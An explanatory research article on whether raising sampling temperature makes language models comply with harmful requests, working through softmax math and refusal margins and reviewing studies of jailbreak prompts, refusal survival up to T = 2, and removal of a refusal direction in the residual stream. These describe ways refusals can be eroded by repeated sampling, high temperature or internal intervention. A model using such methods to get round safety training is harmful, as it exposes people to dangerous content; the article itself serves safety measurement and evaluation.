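# Does sampling temperature change whether a language model complies with harmful requests?

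## What does temperature change when a language model answers a request?

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's text is. The model writes text one piece at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next piece a probability. At a low temperature, the software running the model nearly always picks the most likely piece, and as the temperature rises it picks less likely pieces more often. Users tend to lower the temperature for code and raise it for stories.

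Developers also train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a bomb. A model generates a refusal through the same random choices as any other text, so more randomness might well mean fewer refusals. Whether this happens depends on which part of the system is affected by temperature.

### From a request to a list of probabilities

Language models work in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The software splits a request into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through the network's layers, a few dozen in most models. Each layer computes a result from the lists and adds it back to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

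To predict the next token, the network multiplies the total that has built up at the last token by a matrix, which gives a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A forward pass is one run of the network, from the text so far to the logits for the next token.

Logits can be negative, and they don't add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, and temperature enters here, as a number that divides every logit. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a methods paper on using language models to label research data, gives the standard form:

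p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. At T = 1 the formula returns the distribution the model learned in training (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026), and any other value of T sharpens or flattens that distribution.

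Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of only three tokens, and a user asks it for something harmful. "Sorry", which would begin a refusal, has a logit of 4, "Sure", which would begin a compliant answer, has a logit of 2, and "Lamp", which would begin nonsense, has a logit of 1.

| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| T = 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
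| T = 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

The ranking is the same in every row. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits divided by T, so the ratio of "Sorry" to "Sure" is about 55 to 1 at T = 0.5, 7.4 to 1 at T = 1 and 2.7 to 1 at T = 2. Raising the temperature further brings the odds closer to even, but never makes "Sure" more likely than "Sorry".

"Lamp" also becomes more likely, and a real vocabulary contains many such unlikely tokens. If one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 leads each of the others by 15 logits, the others together hold about 3% of the probability at T = 1. At T = 2 they hold about 98%, and the model writes gibberish. Researchers call this degenerate output, text so incoherent that it neither refuses nor complies.

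### Choosing a token

Decoding turns the model's probabilities into a choice of token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares random sampling to throwing a dart at a strip divided into one piece per token, with longer pieces for likelier tokens. Temperature changes the lengths of the pieces before the dart is thrown.

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit instead of sampling at random. It is called temperature 0 by convention. The formula cannot divide by zero, but the top token's probability approaches 100% as T approaches 0. The same request should therefore always get the same answer, though small numerical differences between runs can change it in practice.

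The usual remedy for gibberish at high temperatures is truncation, which drops unlikely tokens before sampling and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The simplest rule, top-k, keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives an example in which three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 keeps only the first two. Min-p drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that with a fraction of a tenth, the cutoff is 0.08 when the top token has a probability of 0.8, but 0.005 when it has a probability of 0.05, so more tokens remain when no token is very likely.

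In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) say that min-p and similar rules make high temperatures usable. Their refusal experiments go up to T = 2, where plain sampling often produces incoherent text.

Raising the temperature can also change which tokens are candidates, if the software scales the logits before it drops unlikely tokens. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes this order. Suppose the software then applies a top-p of 0.9 to the three tokens above. At T = 0.5, "Sorry" alone has more than 90% of the probability, so "Sure" and "Lamp" are both dropped. At T = 1 only "Lamp" is dropped, and at T = 2 all three tokens stay.

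Some truncation rules keep the same tokens at every temperature. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) places the cut-off using relative gaps between the sorted logits, and these gaps stay the same because temperature divides every logit by the same number. Two studies that both report results at T = 1.5 may therefore have run rather different experiments if they truncated differently.

### After the last layer

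Temperature takes effect only at the end of the forward pass, after the network has read the request, each layer has added to the residual stream, and the matrix has produced the logits, which are then divided by T. It therefore cannot alter the computation behind the first token of the answer. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) similarly says that temperature leaves the model's knowledge unchanged and affects how widely the decoding step explores it.

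*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, calculated probabilities under 29 decoding configurations: seven temperatures, each with four truncation settings, plus greedy decoding. These settings are applied after the network produces its logits, so the researchers ran the network only once over each text, stored the logits and calculated all 29 results from them.

Howard and colleagues built a system that greedily decodes the first few tokens of an answer to check whether a refusal is coming. If so, the system returns the greedy refusal. Otherwise it discards those tokens and samples a new answer at high temperature, reusing the stored computation for the request. It can do this only because that computation is the same at every temperature.

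Temperature can change the computation for later tokens, but only through the tokens already drawn. Given the same text so far, the network computes the same logits at any temperature. After each draw, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Suppose the draw at T = 2 lands on "Sure", which a greedy run would not have chosen. The next forward pass processes the request followed by "Sure", builds a different residual stream from the one it would have built after "Sorry", and may well favour words that continue complying.

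Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These models make their first random draw in the reasoning, and they may make hundreds more before the first word of the answer.

The division by T happens separately at every position, so a single adjustment to the probability of a whole answer at T = 1 does not give its probability at T = 2. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* stresses that the softmax must be recomputed at each token.

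### What counts as compliance

Researchers can't tell from a single token whether a model has complied. A model may open with "Sure" and then decline, or apologize and then supply what the user wanted. Researchers therefore have a judge label whole answers. The judge can be a person, but large studies usually use another language model, which applies written definitions.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) used three labels for answers. A refusal declines the request or redirects the user towards safety. Partial compliance gives limited information with caveats or warnings. Compliance directly answers the harmful request. Of the answers Larsen collected from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the judge marked 83.1% as refusals, 10.9% as partial and 5.9% as compliant. Counting partial answers as compliance would nearly triple the reported compliance rate.

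Judges also disagree with each other. Larsen had two language models label the same answers, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. Agreement by chance would also be high, because most answers were refusals. The study's figures imply that two judges assigning labels at random, each in its usual proportions, would have agreed about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62.

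Howard and colleagues instead took a majority vote among three judge models. They labelled refusal and harmfulness separately, because an answer that doesn't refuse can still be harmless. They also screened out degenerate output, so that nonsense produced at high temperature wasn't counted as a refusal.

With labels in hand, it is possible to define the quantity that temperature might change. For one request r, the compliance probability at temperature T is the total probability of all the answers that a judge would call compliant:

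c_r(T) = sum over compliant answers y of p_T(y_1 | r) × p_T(y_2 | r, y_1) × ...

Here y_1 is the first token of the answer, y_2 the second, and each factor comes from the softmax at that position. There are far too many possible answers to add up, so researchers estimate c_r(T) by sampling several answers and counting. Larsen drew 20 answers to each of 876 harmful requests, five at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. One request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliant ones, a compliance rate of 40%. (That figure pools the four temperatures, so it isn't an estimate of c_r at any one of them.)

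Published results more often give the one-shot rate, which is the share of single sampled answers that comply, averaged over all the requests in a test. An average of 5% could mean that every request has a 1 in 20 chance of getting a compliant answer, or that 1 in 20 requests always gets one and the rest never do. The difference matters when someone repeats a request, because more attempts raise the chance of getting a compliant answer only in the first case. Researchers measure the effect of repeated attempts with the best-of-K rate, the share of requests for which at least one of K answers complies.

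A temperature profile is the curve of compliance rate against temperature, either for one request or averaged over several. If a higher temperature makes the model more likely to comply with some requests and less likely to comply with others, the average profile can stay flat while the individual profiles rise or fall.

### One temperature in the test, another in use

A model may pass its safety test at one temperature but be deployed at another. Larsen notes that standard safety benchmarks typically test each request once, with a fixed temperature and a fixed random seed (the number that starts the random draws). According to Howard and colleagues, three widely used sets of test requests (JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak) don't prescribe a decoding procedure that would keep refusals stable as the temperature changes.

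Temperatures in use vary widely. *The Temperature Parameter*, an advice page from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, recommends 0 for coding and mathematics, 1.3 for general conversation and 1.5 for creative writing, and lists a default of 1. A developer who followed this advice would run the same model at 0 in a coding product and at 1.5 in a creative writing product, so a safety test run at 0 would match only the coding product.

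Early evidence suggests that temperature can somewhat affect whether a model complies. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at T = 1. Howard and colleagues found that, on average across seven open models, 91.9% of refusals under greedy decoding remained refusals at T = 2.

Developers are advised not to change the temperature on some of the newest commercial models, and cannot change it on others. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving it at 1 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. On Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and its successor, any temperature other than the default returns an error, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration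 guide* tells developers to leave the parameter out. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove it whenever the model reasons before answering, and reasoning cannot be turned off on GPT-6 Astra.

The question therefore matters most for open-weight models, whose users can choose any temperature. For the closed models, only the company can check whether its safety tests ran at the temperature its customers get. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google ignores the temperature in a request, and only later generations will return an error. An outside researcher who varied the temperature of Gemini 3.6 Flash from 0 to 2 would get no warning and would probably find almost no change in compliance, because every answer would have come from the same setting.

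## What would a flat temperature profile show about where the decision is made?

If a model refuses the same share of harmful requests at T = 0.5 as at T = 2, the network may settle on refusing at an early stage, with sampling affecting only the wording. The Aithos Foundation measured how often several models broke the rules at different temperatures. The rates for Claude and GPT stayed near zero throughout, and the foundation similarly concluded that their guardrails are "independent of sampling randomness".

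A flat profile does reveal something about a model's logits. It reveals nothing about which part of the network produced them.

### The refusal margin

Suppose that a model has only two possible first tokens for some request: "Sorry", which always leads to a refusal, and "Sure", which always leads to compliance. The refusal margin, D, is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". Softmax gives the probability of compliance as

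c(T) = exp(z_sure/T) / (exp(z_sure/T) + exp(z_sorry/T))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_sure/T) leaves only the margin and the temperature:

c(T) = 1 / (1 + exp(D/T))

| Refusal margin | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 8 | 0.0000001 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| D = 2 | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| D = 1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| D = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D = -2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

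Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving the margin. As the temperature rises, each row's probability moves towards 0.5 without crossing it. In this simple model, raising T from 0.5 to 2 changes the probability of compliance by at most about 27 percentage points, and the largest change occurs at a margin of about 1.4.

At D = 8, compliance is about 160,000 times as likely at T = 2 as at T = 0.5. But a researcher who drew 20 answers at each of the three temperatures would have about a 70% chance of seeing only refusals, which would look like a flat profile. Near-zero rates at every temperature therefore don't show that a guardrail is independent of sampling, because the true rate may rise steeply with temperature and still be too small to observe.

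The formula also works in reverse. Taking the log-odds of refusal, log((1 - c)/c), and multiplying by T gives back D. A model that complies 27% of the time at T = 1 has a margin of about 1. When every answer is a refusal, the data give only a lower bound: 20 refusals out of 20 at T = 2 rule out margins below about 3.6 at the usual 95% confidence level, but can't separate a margin of 8 from one of 80. (An equivalence test, which checks whether a change is smaller than a limit chosen in advance, gives better support for a claim of no effect.)

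### Three ways to get a flat average

Most published profiles average over many requests, and the average can stay flat for quite different reasons.

The profile may be flat because every margin is large. If every margin is +8, average compliance stays below 2% up to T = 2. Large margins can also produce a flat average well above zero if some favor refusal and others favor compliance. With 80% of requests at +8 and 20% at -8, average compliance is 20% at T = 0.5 and 21% at T = 2, and nearly every request gets the same verdict each time.

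Average compliance may stay flat because temperature has opposite effects on requests with opposite margins. Suppose half the requests have a margin of +2 and half have a margin of -2. As the temperature goes from 0.5 to 2, compliance rises from 2% to 27% in the +2 half and falls from 98% to 73% in the -2 half. The average is 50% at every temperature.

Every request may be near a tie between complying and refusing. At an exact tie (D = 0), the model complies half the time at any temperature, so each request's profile is as flat as the average. The random draw still determines every answer, though a reader might infer from the flat line that it has no effect.

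| Margins of the requests | Average at T = 0.5, 1 and 2 | Behaviour of a single request |
|---|---|---|
| Half at +20, half at -20 | 50%, 50%, 50% | Almost always the same verdict |
| Half at +2, half at -2 | 50%, 50%, 50% | Verdict varies more as T rises |
| All at 0 | 50%, 50%, 50% | A coin toss at every T |

Cancellation happens in real models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. They drew 49 answers to each request under each of 49 decoding configurations, with temperatures up to 2. The one-shot rate stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, compliance became less likely for many requests, while for others its probability rose from practically zero to a small value. A mixture of negative and positive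 margins would produce this pattern. Larsen likewise found more flips at higher temperatures without a steady rise in average compliance.

Comparing decisions on the same requests across settings reveals changes that cancel out in the overall rate. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether emotional stories sway models' decisions in healthcare, finance and education. They measured both the change in the approval rate and the flip rate, which is the share of matched pairs in which the two decisions differ. If a story turns ten approvals into denials and ten denials into approvals, the approval rate stays the same, but the flip rate counts all 20 changes. *First Things First* (2026) also compares individual outputs, using Doubao-1.6-seed, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. The model's accuracy varied only moderately between T = 0 and T = 1, and the researchers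 compared individual outputs with those at T = 0 before concluding that its refusal behaviour was stable.

A flat profile is also informative only over the temperatures tested. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how a model's likelihood of adopting an opinion depends on how many other agents hold it. The curves at T = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 overlapped closely, and the paper concluded that its results were not an artefact of the temperature setting. That is reasonable for temperatures up to 0.5. However, compliance with a request that has a refusal margin of 2 would also look flat at those three settings, staying below 2%, and would then rise to 12% at T = 1 and 27% at T = 2.

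### When there are more than two tokens

Real models sample from tens of thousands of tokens, and many openings can lead to a compliant answer. Suppose at T = 1 one refusing token has probability 0.9 and 100 complying tokens have probability 0.001 each. The model then complies 10% of the time.

Raising the temperature to 2 halves every logit, which is equivalent to taking the square root of every probability and rescaling so that they sum to 1. Before rescaling, the refusing token's value is 0.949, and each complying token's is 0.0316, for a combined 3.16. The probability of compliance is therefore 3.16 out of 4.11, or about 77%.

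| Temperature | Refusing token | 100 complying tokens together | Margin implied by the two-token formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 4.5 |
| T = 1 | 90% | 10% | 2.2 |
| T = 2 | 23% | 77% | -2.4 |

The refusing token is the most likely token in every row, so greedy decoding would always refuse. But it loses its majority of the probability because there are so many alternatives. The 50% ceiling of the two-token case therefore no longer applies, and no single number D describes the results. Applying the two-token formula to them would give a margin that changes with temperature and even switches sign.

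The reverse can also happen. If one complying token had a probability of 0.9 and 100 refusing tokens shared the rest equally, compliance would fall from 90% at T = 1 to 23% at T = 2. The Aithos Foundation found that violations by a Mistral model became less frequent as the temperature rose. Either a large number of refusing openings or a simple negative margin could produce such a fall.

Refusals seem to begin in fewer ways than compliant answers do. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B's answers to open-ended questions from WMDP, a benchmark on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Most of the refusals began with "I", while 31% of the other answers began with "The" and 28% with "To". Howard and colleagues found even more uniform wording in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, which began 87 of its 91 greedy refusals of harmful requests in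 one test set with "I'm sorry, but I". These counts pool many requests, and any one request may have fewer plausible openings. Still, they suggest that high temperatures could produce more compliance than the two-token formula predicts.

Truncation could remove the effect. In the example with 100 complying tokens, each has about 3% of the refusing token's probability at T = 2. Min-p with a threshold of 10% would drop them all, so the same logits would produce a flat profile at zero.

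Researchers have extended the refusal margin to many tokens. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues chose a small set of tokens that usually begin a given model's refusals, then compared their total probability with that of all other tokens:

refusal metric = log(sum of p over refusing tokens) - log(sum of p over all other tokens)

In the two-token case at T = 1, this equals D. For several models, the refusing set held only one token, the start of "I cannot". The metric can be computed without generating text, but it treats every other token as non-refusing. At a high temperature, probability on gibberish tokens would therefore lower the metric just as probability on compliant ones would.

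*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing eight refusing tokens with eight complying ones, including "Sure", "Here" and "To". The complying list does not include "The", which was the most common opening of Llama's non-refusals in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares whole answers, subtracting the log-probability of a helpful answer from that of a complete refusal of the same harmless request. This measure includes the text after the opening, but it compares only one refusal with one helpful answer.

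A whole answer also involves many draws, so its temperature profile can take shapes that a single two-token choice can't produce. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) sampled 300 responses to one scenario at each temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 committed the violation in 5.3% of responses at T = 0 and 53.3% at T = 0.6, and the rate fell at higher temperatures. Under the two-token formula, compliance can only move steadily towards 50% as temperature rises. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused the same scenario at every temperature.

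### Three meanings of "decided earlier"

If the compliance rate for a single request stays close to zero over a wide range of temperatures, and truncation isn't the cause, then the refusing options must have a large lead at the output. Saying that the model "decided earlier" goes beyond this, and people use the phrase for three separate claims.

- **Settled by the prompt:** once the network has read the request, almost any sequence of draws will end in a refusal.
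- **Readable in a middle layer:** a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations, can predict the refusal from that layer.
- **Caused by that layer:** changing what the layer adds to the residual stream would change whether the model refuses.

The prompt may determine that a model will refuse even if the refusal can't be read from a middle layer. If the last layer adds the whole margin in favor of refusal, a probe halfway through the network might find nothing, even though the model computes that margin before it samples the first token.

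A probe may also predict refusal from a layer that doesn't cause it. For example, it might detect that the request mentions a bomb, which predicts refusal well regardless of which later layer turns that information into a refusal. A layer may also affect the outcome without determining it. If a layer raises the margin from 0 to 1, compliance at T = 1 falls from 50% to 27%, so the outcome still depends on sampling.

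A profile that stays near zero supports only the claim that the prompt determines the outcome at the temperatures tested. A model that reasons before it answers might still make the decision during its reasoning and reach the same verdict each time.

Varying the temperature can't show which layer made the decision. Suppose three networks with 32 layers each end up with a margin of 8 in favor of refusing the same request. In the first, layer 5 adds the whole margin. In the second, every layer adds 0.25. In the third, layer 32 adds the whole margin. Softmax receives the same two logits in each case, so each network complies with probability 0.0000001 at T = 0.5, 0.0003 at T = 1 and 0.018 at T = 2. Even millions of answers sampled at every temperature wouldn't show which network had produced them.

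*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer with a single digit and calculated temperature profiles from one set of next-token scores, without sampling any answers. Such a profile can't contain information about the layers that wasn't already in the final scores. For a longer answer, the profile depends on the scores at many positions, but these are also outputs of the last layer.

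Finding out what happens inside a model requires examining its internal states. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* converted the state at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. On open-ended questions, the refusal built up gradually across the layers. When the same subjects were presented as multiple-choice questions, the correct letter suddenly became the leading prediction in the middle layers. Temperature doesn't affect either pattern.

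Readouts of this kind show where a refusal is readable, but Howard and colleagues, who also read predictions from the layers, caution that their readout doesn't identify the point that causes the refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested causes by intervening in the computation. They identified a direction in the residual stream (a pattern of activation) that differed between harmful and harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, it came from layer 12 of 32. The harmful requests in their validation set all started with a refusal metric of at least zero, and removing the direction lowered the average to -9.7. Harmless requests started at zero or below, and adding the direction raised their average to 7.7.

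### What counts as a sampling artefact

People sometimes cite a flat profile as evidence that a result is not a "sampling artefact", but this term can mean two things. Strictly, a difference between two results is a sampling artefact if both come from the same probabilities, so the difference would disappear with enough new samples. For example, a model with a 5% chance of complying with a request might comply three times in one batch of 20 answers and never in the next. The difference between the batches is a sampling artefact, but the model's 5% chance of complying is not.

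A rise in compliance with temperature is a real effect of the decoding setting, so it isn't an artefact in this sense either. With a margin of 1, the probability of compliance is 12% at T = 0.5 and 38% at T = 2, and more samples would confirm the difference.

*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares a model's token probabilities, which it calls "belief", with the tokens drawn, which it calls "choice". In one test a model made a shopping decision about Pampers nappies 1,000 times at each temperature. At T = 1 the two measures gave almost the same average market share, but the choices varied far more from run to run. That extra variation comes from the draws, and averaging over enough runs removes it.

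Even when the profile is sloped, the randomness enters only when the software draws a token, not in the network's own computation. The slope shows that the margin is small but not where it came from, because layer 5 could have set a margin of either 1 or 8.

Some flips appear even without sampling, so they must come from the network. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares models with compressed copies of themselves. Compression changes the logits, and at some positions it changes which token ranks first. Dividing the logits by the temperature never changes their ranking, so compression changes the top token at the same positions whatever the temperature.

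### The flatness argument in a study of content moderation

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work at Reddit, infer an underlying cause from a flat line. Their study is about whether moderation decisions follow a community's written rules, not about refusal, but the argument has the same form.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite audits a proposed decision to remove or approve a post, given the post, the rules and some precedents. It writes out its reasoning, cites a rule, states whether the rules would also support the opposite decision, and then rates the proposed decision as robustly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible. O'Herlihy and Català combine the model's token probabilities at several of these steps into a stability score. They repeat the audit 1,000 times and use the standard deviation of the score to measure how unstable the reasoning is.

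The temperature test used 100 contested cases, 50 that an earlier evaluation had classed as "Flippers" and 50 it had classed as "Stable". Each case was run 1,000 times at each of four temperatures, for 400,000 runs in all. A case counted as unstable if between 10% and 90% of its 1,000 ratings at a given temperature were "indefensible".

| | T = 0.1 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
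| Average spread, Flippers | 0.226 | 0.248 | 0.262 | 0.265 |
| Average spread, Stable | 0.139 | 0.151 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| Unstable cases, Flippers | 62% | 68% | 74% | 78% |
| Unstable cases, Stable | 26% | 30% | 28% | 36% |
| Ratings of "defensible", all runs | 71.1% | 71.3% | 72.2% | 73.0% |

If sampling noise causes most of the variation, O'Herlihy and Català expect the ratio to approach 1 as the temperature rises, because noise would outweigh the differences between the groups. If ambiguity in the rules causes most of it, they expect the ratio to stay flat. They describe the observed ratios as flat and conclude that ambiguity is the main cause.

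The ratio of the two groups' spreads does not show growth that both groups share. From T = 0.1 to T = 1, the spread grew by 17% among the Flippers and by 25% among the Stable cases. If the temperature had multiplied both spreads by ten, the ratio would have stayed the same, even though sampling would have had a large effect.

The counts of unstable cases show the effect of temperature more directly. At T = 0.1, 31 Flippers and 13 Stable cases were unstable, 44 in total. At T = 1, 39 Flippers and 18 Stable cases were unstable, 57 in total. Only the temperature had changed, so it must have contributed to the additional 13. The ratio fell about a sixth of the way to 1, which is the direction the noise explanation predicts. O'Herlihy and Català don't say how fast it should fall if noise dominates, and they didn't test above T = 1, so it is hard to tell whether this drop is small.

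Ambiguity and sampling can both contribute to the variation in ratings, so they aren't really competing explanations. All 1,000 runs of a case had the same post, rules and proposed decision, so the rules were equally ambiguous in every run. Apart from numerical differences, the runs diverged because the software drew different tokens. Ambiguous rules may make the model's options closer in probability, and random draws then turn near-ties into different ratings. Similarly, compliance in the two-token formula depends on D/T, so it makes no sense to ask whether D or T is responsible for most of it.

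Instability seems to be a lasting property of a case, since cases that were unstable in an earlier evaluation were still less stable than the others at every temperature up to 1. O'Herlihy and Català also ranked the cases by how uncertain the model was when citing a rule, and the rankings at T = 0.1 and T = 1 were similar, with a correlation of 0.878. The instability could come from ambiguous rules, confusing posts or some weakness of the auditing model.

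The study calls the overall share of defensible ratings "temperature-invariant" because that share rose only from 71.1% to 73.0%. But 13 more cases became unstable over the same temperature range, so the changes in individual cases must have been small or largely cancelled out. As further evidence of stability, the study reports that the decisions to remove or approve never flipped at T = 0.1, even when the reasoning was unstable. The auditing model receives each decision as a fixed input, however, so sampling from the model couldn't have changed it.

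Another experiment in the same study gives better evidence about the rules. O'Herlihy and Català had the model audit 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large question-and-answer community, under three versions of the same rules. With only the rules' titles, the model classified the opposite decision as also supportable in 18.2% of cases. This fell to 8.8% with short descriptions added and to 7.4% with the full text, including examples and exceptions. Because only the wording of the rules changed, the drop shows that vague rules create ambiguity. The experiment didn't measure how much the audits vary when repeated. Running the same cases 1,000 times under each version of the rules would show whether clearer rules also reduce that variation.

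## Does the share of harmful requests a model complies with rise with temperature?

The share rises with temperature in most tests, but only by a few percentage points. A model that already complies with most of the requests in a test may comply less often at a higher temperature.

### An early test with opposite trends

*Can LLMs Have a Fever?* (Chan, Chan and Poh, 2024) tested ChatGPT and three open models: Llama 2 13B, Vicuna 33B and Mistral 7B. Two students and their mentor at a defence laboratory wrote the report, which Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency published. They combined 40 forbidden questions with 24 texts written to get round a model's safeguards, and sent each combination three times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1, which gave 2,880 answers per model at each temperature. They counted any answer containing profanity as a successful attack and had ChatGPT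 judge the rest. ChatGPT's verdicts were 91.5% accurate in a random sample.

As the temperature rose, Llama 2 and ChatGPT complied more often, while Vicuna and Mistral complied less often. The students had expected all four to comply more often. They noticed afterwards that Vicuna and Mistral already complied with most of the requests at T = 0, so added randomness could turn more answers into refusals than into compliance.

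The margin formula predicts this pattern because a higher temperature moves the probability of complying with each request towards 50%. A model with mostly positive margins should therefore comply more often as the temperature rises, and a model with mostly negative margins should comply less often.

The prediction doesn't always hold for averages, because the sizes of the margins matter too. A model that complies with a minority of requests at T = 0 can comply with even fewer at T = 1. Suppose 70% of requests have a margin of +8 and 30% have a margin of -1. With greedy decoding, the model complies with 30% of requests. At T = 1, it still refuses almost every request in the first group but complies with only 73% of the second, so its average compliance drops to 22%.

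Chan and colleagues also sent the 40 questions without the added texts. Compliance stayed roughly constant across temperatures in all four models, and ChatGPT never complied. Plain questions may have larger margins than questions with an attack added, which would make compliance change less with temperature. But with only 120 answers per model at each temperature, Chan and colleagues could easily have missed a change of two or three percentage points.

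### Repeated sampling up to T = 1

A larger experiment, reported in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), found a small rise in one model. Broadwater repeatedly sent the same requests to Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model from Google, at different temperatures. The requests came from AIR-BENCH, a test set organized by the risks named in regulations and company policies, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The failure rate was about 5.5% at T = 0, 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1.

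These aren't quite compliance rates, because Broadwater counted an answer as a failure if it was harmful, was incoherent, or didn't explicitly refuse a harmful request. Under the last rule, an answer that offered only safe, general advice still failed.

Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a second paper from April, reports the same three rates and adds that the model answered each request 100 times at each temperature. Both papers describe the same experiment on one model, so the second is not a replication.

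Broadwater then tested four models on 90 other requests, five from each of 18 risk categories, at T = 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B changed little relative to their margins of error. The rate for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from about 8% to about 3%.

That five-point drop is weak evidence about compliance, because most of it must come from fewer incoherent answers. At T = 0, 6.1% of GPT-OSS's answers were incoherent and only 1.7% were harmful or failed to refuse, so even if all the harmful answers and non-refusals had disappeared, they would account for only 1.7 points of the drop.

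Gemma's failure rate rose with temperature in the first test but not in the second, even though both used the same model and similar temperatures. At T = 0, it was 5.5% on the first set of requests and 19.5% on the second. That 14-point difference is much larger than the two-point change from T = 0 to T = 1.

In the April paper, Broadwater writes that failure rates in the four-model test increased at higher temperatures, but gives no rates by temperature for those models. The February paper gives these rates, and they don't clearly rise with temperature for any of the four models.

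In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) varied temperature together with quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. They tested nine models from six families at three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 answers, roughly 2,000 from each of the 161 configurations.

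The average rate of harmful answers changed only modestly with temperature, even in models whose individual decisions became much less stable. Prasad and Pal's measure of decision instability reached 53.0% at T = 1 among the more vulnerable models. Larsen also found that decisions flipped on 18% to 28% of requests across the tested temperatures and seeds.

For comparison, quantizing the models from 16 bits to 4 left the rate of harmful answers the same or lower in seven of the nine models, but nearly doubled it in the weakest, SmolLM3-3B, from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal also tested whether quantization and a higher temperature together increase harmful answers by more than the sum of their separate effects. Their index of this extra increase ranged from -0.195 to +0.045, where a negative value means that the combined effect was smaller than the sum. Temperature results for a full-precision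 model may therefore be a reasonable guide to its quantized copies, which many people run on their own computers.

### How many refusals survive up to T = 2

The most detailed measurements above T = 1 come from tests of refusal-gated decoding. To show that their system preserves refusals, Howard and colleagues had to measure how many ordinary sampling loses. They gave seven open models 2,650 requests: 200 from JailbreakBench, 450 from XSTest and 2,000 from WildJailbreak. The models should refuse 1,300 and answer the other 1,350, many of which look dangerous but are harmless.

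Each model answered every request once under greedy decoding and ten times at each of T = 1, 1.5 and 2, with at most 128 tokens per answer. The researchers then calculated how often the sampled answers were still coherent refusals, counting only the requests that the model had refused under greedy decoding.

In the table below, the first three numeric columns show this survival rate averaged over the three request sets. The last two show, among requests the model refused under greedy decoding, the share that received a coherent non-refusal in at least one of the ten sampled answers.

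| Model | Survival, T = 1 | Survival, T = 1.5 | Survival, T = 2 | Any non-refusal in 10, T = 1 | Any non-refusal in 10, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.1% | 92.8% | 91.5% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.4% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 86.7% | 14.2% | 28.4% |
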